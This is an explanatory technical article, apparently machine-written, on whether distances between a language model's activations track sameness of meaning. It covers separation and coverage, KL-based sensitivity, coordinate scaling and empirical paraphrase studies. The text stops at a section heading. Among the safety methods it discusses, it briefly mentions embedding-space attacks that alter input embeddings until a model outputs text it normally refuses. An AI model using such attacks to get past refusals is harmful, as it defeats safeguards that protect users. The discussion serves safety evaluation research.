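# When Distance Between a Language Model's Internal Representations Tracks Sameness of Meaning

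## What do "close" and "same meaning" refer to inside a language model?

A large language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It converts each piece of its input text into a vector, changes those vectors over many layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers can measure how far apart two texts are inside the model by calculating the distance between their vectors. Several AI safety methods rely on this measurement, treating a short distance as a sign that two internal states have the same meaning, or a long one as a sign that the meaning has changed.

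In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed treating a word's meaning as a point in space and similarity of meaning as the distance between points. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, traces today's vectors back to that proposal. Linguists in the same period hypothesized that words found in similar surroundings have similar meanings, which is why a machine can learn the points from text alone. Both ideas concern similarity of meaning, but a safety argument usually needs sameness, which is a stricter standard.

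### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "So long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

To get there, the model first looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, and before any context comes in it is the same wherever the token occurs. The embedding, usually with some information about position, starts off a running vector at that token's place in the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write a layer as two additions:

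$$o = x + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(x)), \qquad h = o + \text{FFN}(\text{LayerNorm}(o))$$

Attention is the only component that brings in information from other positions, which in these models are always earlier ones. The feedforward network (FFN) works on a single position at a time, and LayerNorm rescales a vector before either of them uses it. Large models stack 12 to 96 such layers, or more. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's output so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The paper gives the stream's size as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the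 scores into probabilities.

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. "Representation" covers both embeddings and activations. A text of 12 tokens in a model of 32 layers has 384 activations at the layers' outputs, so "the distance between two texts" is undefined until someone picks a layer and a position. People often pick the last token because attention can gather information from the whole text there, and the model uses that position to predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the highest layers. Two texts could therefore be close at layer 2 because they end in the same word, and close at layer 30 because the same word should follow.

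### Two measures of closeness

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones.

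Osgood's approach gives vectors small enough to work with by hand. It scores a word on three scales: how pleasant it is, how intense it is, and how much control it conveys. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) list "courageous" as (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) and "music" as (7.7, 5.6, 6.5). The differences are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.9, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.95. The dot product is 140.5 and the lengths are 12.21 and 11.53, so the cosine is 0.998. The two words are very close by both measures but aren't interchangeable, because the scales measure only the feeling a word conveys. "Heartbreak", at (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), is 6.7 away from "courageous" but still has a cosine of 0.89 with it, because vectors with only positive components all point into the same part of the space. Whether a cosine counts as high therefore depends on the cosines of other pairs in the same space.

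Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can also rank neighbours differently. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near certain words in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". By cosine, "digital" is closer to "information" (0.996) than to "cherry" (0.018). By Euclidean distance, it is closer to "cherry" (2,404) than to "information" (2,833). The reversal comes from vector length alone, since "information" has much larger counts and so a much longer vector.

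Inside a language model, the case for cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, is less clear. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, so an activation and its exact double give the next component the same input. That is a reason to ignore length. But the residual stream carries the longer vector onward, and the same addition from a later layer changes its direction less, so length still affects the inputs to later components.

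Safety methods that alter a representation usually cap the size of the alteration. A perturbation ball is the set of all vectors within a chosen Euclidean distance $r$, the radius, of a given embedding or activation $h$:

$$B_r(h) = \{\,h' : \lVert h'-h\rVert \le r\,\}$$

The ball's radius limits the total change to a vector, which in a space with many dimensions can consist of many tiny changes. For example, shifting each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 moves the vector a distance of 1. The ball also contains every vector within that radius, including those that no text would produce. A vocabulary is finite, so almost every point in a ball around a token's embedding matches no token.

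Much of the everyday confidence in distance comes from sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text, produced by a model trained to compare texts. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) uses sentence embeddings to measure how differently people understand the same concept, and states as a premise that similar inputs lie closer together. Training supports that premise for sentence embeddings, because developers tune those models on human judgements of similarity. The activations of an ordinary language model come from training to predict the next token, which does not directly reward placing two wordings of the same thought close together.

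### Three things "same meaning" can be

The most familiar sense of "same meaning" is paraphrase. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two texts as equivalent if and only if each entails the other. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the example pair "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish."

Whether two prompts produce the same behaviour depends on the model. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) defines a prompt's meaning as the probabilities the model gives to every possible continuation. If all these probabilities are the same for two prompts, we can't distinguish the prompts by the model's outputs. Matching only on the next token is a weaker condition. For example, "The square root of 4 is" and "One plus one is" should both make "2" the most likely next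 token, but what follows the "2" may well differ.

Sameness of task status means that the same response is correct for both texts. For a safety method, that response is often a refusal.

Two requests can match in meaning, task status or behaviour without matching in all three. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate safety training with the question "How can I embezzle money?", where the preferred answer declines and the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. The French version, "Comment puis-je détourner des fonds ?", is a paraphrase, since whatever answers one question answers the other. Both questions call for refusal, but the model's behaviour differs because a refusal in French shares few tokens with one in English. A request for help breaking into a stranger's bank account also calls for refusal, and the model may open its reply with the same words it used for the English question, even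 though the two requests are not paraphrases.

Two paraphrases in the same language can also lead to different behaviour. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) discusses two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances but have different likely continuations. Strict paraphrase is also rare. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares "Do you know how to play chess?" with "Can you play chess?", which most people would call the same question. But the second can also be a way of asking whether a board is available or whether now is a good time to play.

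These senses of "same meaning" depend on different facts: paraphrase on language, behaviour on what one model does, and task status on a standard that people set. This difference matters when an experimenter alters an activation directly. The altered vector comes with no text to paraphrase, but the experimenter can still run the rest of the model from it and observe the behaviour. The vector has a task status only if someone stipulates one, for instance by declaring that refusal remains the right response.

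### Separation and coverage

"Distance tracks meaning" conflates two converse claims. Here, $d$ is the distance, $r$ is the radius that counts as near, and $h \sim h'$ means that $h$ and $h'$ have the "same meaning" in whichever sense is being used.

- Separation: if $d(h,h') \le r$, then $h \sim h'$. Nearby states mean the same.
- Coverage: if $h \sim h'$, then $d(h,h') \le r$. States that mean the same lie nearby.

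Neither separation nor coverage implies the other. Suppose four texts lie on a line, the first two share one meaning, the last two share another, and texts count as near when they are within a distance of 1. If the texts are at 0, 5, 10 and 15, no two are near each other, so separation holds but coverage fails. If they are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, every pair is near, so coverage holds but separation fails. Both hold if the texts are at 0, 0.2, 10 and 10.2.

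Real texts can also be near each other with different meanings, or far apart with the same meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check that compares sentence embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and its reversal, to administer it, had a cosine of 0.96. Among 15 faithful rewrites of other instructions, the lowest cosine was 0.87. If "near" means a cosine of at least 0.95, the reversal counts as near the original instruction, while at least one faithful rewrite does not.

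| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Fits both conditions | Breaks separation: "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" (0.96) |
| Far | Breaks coverage: an instruction and a faithful rewrite of it (0.87) | Fits both conditions |

These scores come from sentence embeddings, so they don't establish anything about a language model's activations. But they show that both failures can occur in one space at one threshold. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix both, because the reversal scores higher than a faithful rewrite.

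Neither condition is definite without a specific radius. Separation is almost trivial to satisfy with a small enough radius, and coverage with a large enough one. Both hold only if the radius is at least as large as the largest distance between states with the same meaning and smaller than the smallest distance between states with different meanings.

The choice of sense for "same meaning" similarly affects whether separation or coverage is harder to satisfy. Under strict paraphrase, hardly any two texts count as the same, so almost any close pair violates separation, while few pairs can violate coverage. Task status is much coarser. If every request that deserves refusal counts as the same, separation is easier to satisfy, but coverage requires questions about embezzling, poisons and stolen passwords to all lie within one radius of each other.

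### Where safety methods use the two conditions

Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an optimiser changes its activations within a perturbation ball. It seems to need separation in the task-status sense, because its training target is correct only if the right response stays the same throughout the ball. To protect against harmful prompts that nobody wrote down, it seems to need coverage as well, since the activations of those prompts would have to fall inside the ball.

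An embedding-space attack alters the input embeddings until the model produces a chosen output, such as text it normally refuses to write. An evaluator who counts that output as an answer to the original prompt seems to need separation, because the altered input must still be the same request.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Some evaluations take a large change in the model's representations as evidence of forgetting. They measure the distance between the representations that two versions of the model produce for the same text, and infer a difference from a large distance. This inference is the contrapositive of coverage, because if sameness guarantees a small distance, a large distance rules out sameness.

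Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during a run, which is meant to change a concept, say from formal to casual. The vector is usually the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering seems to need separation, because the shifted activation has to mean what nearby activations from real prompts mean. The averaging also seems to need some coverage, because a mean represents a set of prompts well only if their activations are reasonably close together.

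## What must hold mathematically for distance to track meaning?

Same behaviour is the easiest of the three senses of "same meaning" to treat mathematically. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the layers above an activation are a function from a vector $h$ to logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. As $h$ moves, the logits must change slowly enough for separation to hold and fast enough for coverage to hold.

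### Bounds on how fast and how slowly the output changes

A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$\lVert f(h')-f(h)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h'-h\rVert$$

A step of length $r$ therefore changes the logits by at most $Lr$. If we count two states as behaving the same when their logits differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, separation holds at any radius up to $\varepsilon/L$. A smooth network always has some finite $L$ inside a bounded region, but a large $L$ makes the guaranteed radius tiny.

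Suppose that two coordinates of an activation, $a$ and $b$, settle whether a model refuses a request:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 4a + 0.04b$$

Here $p$ is the probability of refusing, and the left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is 0.5. The steepest direction is almost parallel to $a$, so $L$ is about 4. A radius of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the log-odds change by no more than 0.2. But a step of 5 along $b$ also changes them by only 0.2, so the radius is a hundred times smaller than it needs to be in that direction.

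Coverage needs a bound in the other direction, a positive constant $m$ such that

$$\lVert f(h')-f(h)\rVert \ge m\,\lVert h'-h\rVert$$

States whose logits differ by at most $\varepsilon$ then lie within $\varepsilon/m$ of each other. The refusal example has no such $m$. Raising $a$ by 0.05 and lowering $b$ by 5 changes the log-odds by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so repeating that step can move the state any distance without changing the behaviour. If every vector counts as a state, a single direction that has no effect on the later layers' output makes coverage fail at every radius.

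Even when both constants exist, they leave a gap. Pairs of states closer than $\varepsilon/L$ behave the same, pairs farther apart than $\varepsilon/m$ behave differently, and pairs in between can do either. The gap closes only if $m = L$, which would mean that every direction affects the output equally. Otherwise, one radius can satisfy both conditions only if the distances between the relevant states fall outside the gap, for instance because the states form tight clusters that are far apart. Whether the states produced by real texts meet this condition has to be tested empirically.

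This argument applies best when an experimenter alters one activation in one run. It is weaker for comparing two texts, because later attention layers also bring in information from earlier positions, which differs between the texts. Two prompts could have nearly the same activation at the last token in layer 10 and still get different predictions because of what layer 11 brings in. The function from activation to prediction is the same for every text only after the last attention step.

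### Measuring distance by the effect on the output

The constant $L$ describes only the most sensitive direction. To compare directions, we can measure a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$. If a step changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the softmax formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{p'_y} = \log\sum_y p_y e^{\Delta z_y} - \sum_y p_y\,\Delta z_y$$

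This is zero when $\Delta z$ is zero. Its slope there is zero too, because KL can't be negative and so has its minimum at that point. The first term that matters for a small change is therefore the quadratic one, and differentiating twice gives its matrix, $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. For a small step $d$ in the activation, $\Delta z$ is approximately $Jd$, where the Jacobian $J$ lists how fast each logit changes with each coordinate. Substituting gives

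$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top F\,\Delta z \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top J^\top F J\, d$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for steps at intermediate layers, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the step's length. The curvature of the later layers adds no quadratic term of its own, because it is multiplied by the slope of the KL, which is zero at the starting point. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, $J^\top F J$ is therefore the exact second derivative of the KL there.

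The expression $\Delta z^\top F \Delta z$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A small step therefore has no effect, to this order, if the later layers cancel it so that $Jd$ is zero. It also has no effect if it raises every logit by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It has very little effect if it changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens.

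In the refusal example, starting from log-odds of zero, the matrix is

$$J^\top F J = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}16 & 0.16\\ 0.16 & 0.0016\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0.04\\ 0.04 & 0.0004\end{pmatrix}$$

| Step | Length | Probability of refusing | KL by the formula (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 along $a$ | 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 along $b$ | 5 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
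| 0.05 along $a$ and −5 along $b$ | 5 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The step along $b$ is ten times as long as the step along $a$, but its KL is less than an eightieth as large, so Euclidean distance ranks the two steps in the wrong order.

The formula is reliable only for small steps, and it can mislead badly when a model is confident. Suppose the log-odds start at 10, so that the probability of refusing is 0.99995. A step of −5 along $a$ takes them to −10, and the model now almost never refuses. The exact KL is about 10 nats, but the formula gives 0.009, because $F$ is close to zero wherever one outcome is nearly certain. A refusal can thus appear insensitive to small steps in every direction although a longer step reverses it. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact version that takes account of $F$ along the whole straight path between the two sets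 of logits, where $p(t)$ is the distribution a fraction $t$ of the way along:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta z^\top F(p(t))\,\Delta z\,dt$$

For the reversed refusal, the path passes through the region where the model is undecided and $F$ is large, so the integral gives the correct value.

Real models are also far more sensitive in some directions than in others. Wang and colleagues computed $J^\top F J$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the effect, was 2% to 17% of 768, depending on the layer. The largest sensitivity was about 10 million times the smallest. Since KL grows with the square of a step's length, a step in the least sensitive direction would have to be about 3,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to have the same effect.

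For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank at early and middle layers was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions. The method kept only the top 50 directions for these larger models, so it couldn't have measured a rank above about 1.2%. About three quarters of the way up the layers, the sensitivities were less uneven: the ratio of largest to smallest fell by a factor of 3 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. A radius that suits one layer may therefore be wrong for another layer of the same model.

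All of these figures concern only the next token. A direction that has no effect on the next token can still affect a later one, because attention at later positions uses information from the current position. The KL for a whole continuation is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, none of which can be negative, so the next-token KL is a lower bound on the KL for the whole continuation.

### Why the model doesn't come with a ruler

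Euclidean distance depends on the units of each coordinate, and a model's behaviour doesn't determine those units. In the refusal example, we could replace $b$ with $\tilde b = b/100$ and multiply its weight by 100. The log-odds become $4a + 4\tilde b$, and the model behaves exactly as before. But the length of the step along $b$ falls from 5 to 0.05, so a step that was ten times as long as the step along $a$ is now a tenth as long. The output-based distance stays the same, because the change in $J$ cancels the change in units.

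Cosine similarity has the same problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosine 0, and a user is at (2, 1). The user's scores for the items are 3 and 1. If we divide every item's second coordinate by 10 and multiply every user's by 10, the user is at (2, 10) and the scores are still 3 and 1. But the items are now at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine is 0.98.

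Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective puts no constraint on this scaling. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted scalings of the same solution gave very different cosines. A second common objective penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

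The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles between vectors unconstrained, and that normalising the vectors fixes it. This argument works well for sentence embeddings whose training directly compares normalised vectors, but less well for activations, which come from next-token training.

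Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, find the same freedom at a language model's last step. The model scores each token by the dot product of its final vector $\lambda$ and the token's unembedding vector $\gamma$, which is one row of the last matrix. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma) = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

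so we can transform both sets of vectors without changing any probability. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one set of angles over another. The architecture, or a penalty on large weights, might still do so, as the second recommender objective does.

How much of this freedom to change coordinates a real network has depends on where we read the vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers attention, which compares positions through dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. Compensating changes to the query and key weight matrices leave ordinary dot-product attention the same but can change the cosines between keys arbitrarily. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to doubt cosines there. The paper also lists which measurements each change of coordinates preserves.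 Rotation and uniform rescaling both preserve the cosine between two directions. Rotation also preserves distances, but rescaling doesn't, so a perturbation ball's radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the activations around it.

Yao and colleagues accept that the distances in a trained network are facts about that network, even if other weights might have done the same job. But they argue that anyone who wants to generalise from those distances must first show that they are stable across training runs. An evaluator can measure distances directly in the exact model that a company will deploy, but cannot assume that the same radius applies to the next model.

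Park and colleagues propose choosing the ruler on principle. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely of each other, as English versus French can with male versus female. A "causal inner product" is one that puts such concepts at right angles. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. From this they derive a family of such products, of which they use the simplest:

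$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

The covariance is computed over the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the directions for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly at right angles. Moving the final vector in the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

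But the right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they occur almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles anyway. The proposal also leaves one free choice per dimension. Park and colleagues don't address intermediate layers, where most safety methods operate.

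### A few coordinates can dominate the score

In the refusal example, the states (2, 100) and (−2, 100) have a cosine of 0.999. Their log-odds are 12 and −4, so the model almost always refuses in the first state and rarely does in the second. The cosine is high because both states have the same large value of $b$, although each unit of $b$ has little effect on the output.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early language models with 768 coordinates per activation. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's share. In two of XLNet's late layers, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine across 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They also removed the most dominant coordinates and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original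 cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, after they removed three coordinates, the rest explained only 23% of the variation in the original cosines. In XLNet's last layer, after they removed one, the rest explained less than 3%. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to whether a token was at the start of the text, so two tokens could score as similar for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

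Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation largely fixed the problem. Cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers, and the exceptions were early layers of BERT. This correction is also a choice about how to measure distance, since it scales each coordinate by how much it varies across a body of text. A coordinate that varies little but strongly affects whether the model refuses a request would get no extra weight for that effect.

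### Nearly the same outputs, very different representations

Unlearning evaluations compare the representations of two models. If two models have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, their final-layer vectors must be linear transformations of each other, provided that the vectors span the whole space. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if the probabilities are only almost the same, as measured by a small KL divergence, the vectors need not be even approximately linearly related.

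The construction starts with a classifier whose unembedding vectors, one per label, all have the same length $\rho$ and point in different directions. Each input's final vector is closer in angle to the correct label's vector than to any other label's. A second model swaps the labels' positions and moves each cluster of inputs along with its label, so every input keeps the same angle to its own label but has different neighbouring labels. For a suitable swap, no linear transformation turns one model's final vectors into the other's. As $\rho$ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same label for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero, while the inputs' final vectors don't change.

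When Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001 or below. The KL barely reflects this difference because it gives almost no weight to unlikely outcomes, which is also why $F$ nearly vanishes in a confident model. For example, two models can both give a picture's label "cat" nearly all the probability but differ on whether "dog" or "spaceship" is the next most likely label.

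Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that counts unlikely labels too. Its main ingredient compares the two models' log-probabilities for a label $y$ across inputs $x$:

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

Here $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the log-probability of $y$ and that of a fixed reference label. The full distance takes the largest such value over labels, along with a matching quantity across labels for each chosen input and small terms that make it a proper metric. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, ranging from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates. Closeness in this stricter sense therefore carries over to the representations, but the bound is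 loose. For $M$ = 4,096, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8,192.

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers' final vectors had only two coordinates. Two runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the vectors for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run and between those for automobiles and horses in the other. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which isn't small, so this pair shows that models can perform about equally well with different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can. On simpler synthetic tasks, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models. The theory covers only final-layer vectors, and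 extending it to earlier layers remains an open problem.

### Distinct prompts have distinct states

A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this is almost certainly true of the map from prompts to final-layer activations at the last token. The theorem assumes:

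- a decoder-only transformer, the kind in which attention only looks back, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness;
- random starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian;
- a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a state is zero. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one,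 and they show that gradient descent can't map a region with volume onto a set with no volume. An engineer could still make two prompts share a state deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. No pair came within their collision threshold of 0.000001. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

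| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

A harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B started with the 10 prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. Comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model again turned up no collisions. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, so the growth in distances across layers doesn't show that later layers separate meanings better. Each model also has its own scale, so Phi's distance of 9.020 doesn't show that it distinguishes prompts better than Llama does.

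Because the states are distinct, someone with the activations at every position of a layer can work out the prompt one token at a time. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. They also prove that recovery still works if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different tokens would produce there, given the tokens before it. This is a kind of separation, but it concerns which text produced the state. If the later layers are sensitive enough, the noise could still change the model's behavior.

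Injectivity guarantees only that distances between different prompts are greater than zero. Separation and coverage depend on which distances are small and which are large. If a model's states were randomly reassigned among its prompts, one per prompt, the mapping would still be injective and have the same smallest distance, but a prompt's nearest neighbour could be about anything. Two paraphrases are different prompts, so the theorem implies that their states differ, but not that those states are closer together than the states of two unrelated prompts. The theorem also applies to a randomly initialized network that has learned nothing about language.

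## On ordinary text, do closer representations mean closer meanings?

A model could arrange distinct states in any way, so researchers have to measure whether distance tracks meaning on real text. They have done so in both ordinary generative language models and sentence-embedding models, but a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

### Evidence that meaning shapes the distances

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, generated a paraphrase for each of about 2,000 short English sentences. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They ran the originals and paraphrases through DeepSeek-V3, a generative model with 671 billion parameters. For each original, they then ranked the paraphrases by cosine similarity. In the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the top three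 85% of the time.

How well this works depends on the layer. The same researchers also scored how well the nearest neighbours among the originals matched those among the paraphrases, from 0 for unrelated sets to 1 for a perfect match. In DeepSeek-V3, the score was low in the early layers, high in the central layers, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Early layers mostly reflect the words of the input, which differ between paraphrases. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave broadly similar results, but Gemma's score peaked earlier and then dipped.

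Translations show a similar pattern. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from novels, with English on one side and one of six other languages on the other. For each English sentence $i$, they found the nearest other English sentence, $j^*(i)$. They then checked how the translation of $j^*(i)$ ranked among the neighbours of the translation of $i$, where rank 1 is the nearest. The information imbalance is the average of these ranks, scaled by the number of sentences $N$:

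$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

This measure of mismatch is near 0 if neighbours in one language are also neighbours in the other, and about 1 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated. In DeepSeek-V3 it was lowest in the central layers for all six languages, although the match was weaker for Hungarian. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern across layers but weaker matches. Averaging the activations of many tokens gave a better match than using the last token alone, so a method that reads only the last token may miss some of the shared meaning. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also reports that a sentence and its translation have more similar activations than unrelated sentences do, especially in the middle layers of multilingual models.

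Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, explain why the match peaks in the middle. They assume that language has a hidden hierarchy, and that all languages share its abstract levels but differ in lower levels, such as vocabulary. To predict the next word, a model works up from the words to the abstract levels, then back down to a word in the right language. The middle layers hold the shared content, but they must also carry the language-specific details that later layers need, so the match is never perfect. The theory predicts that subtracting the part of a layer that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer will improve the match, because this removes details carried forward. The subtraction did improve the match across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on English–Romanian and English–Polish sentence pairs.

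But the information imbalance never directly compares an English sentence with its translation. It would be near 0 even if a model kept English and Italian in two distant regions, as long as both regions had the same internal layout. So it can't establish coverage, which requires a sentence and its translation to be close to each other. Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial languages and found a related mismatch. When no training sentence mixed the languages, the neighbourhoods still matched, but a linear classifier trained to read a shared abstract feature in one language didn't transfer well to the other. It transferred only when the training data contained enough mixed-language sentences. A perturbation ball around an English prompt might therefore leave out its French translation, even at a layer where the two languages have matching neighbourhoods.

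It isn't obvious why next-token training should group texts by meaning. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations, but a long text rarely appears twice in the training data, so the model usually sees only one continuation for it. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reproduced this situation with artificial languages, including one in which each input had a colour and a shape, and each combination had its own label. The labels did not indicate which inputs shared a colour or a shape, but early in training the last-layer vectors of inputs that did were closer together. Semantic structure can thus arise without direct supervision, but further training can remove it. In the largest model, this structure had weakened by the end of 10,000 passes through the data, and the vectors of inputs with different labels were moving towards equal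 distances from each other.

Developers typically train sentence-embedding models contrastively, directly minimising the distances between similar texts and maximising those between dissimilar ones, as *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) explains. The results agree well with human judgement overall. The survey *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2026) lists a correlation of 0.867 for SimCSE-RoBERTa-large, a contrastively trained model from 2021. A model with a high correlation over a broad set of sentence pairs can still make serious errors on a particular kind of pair.

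### Grammar and wording shape them too

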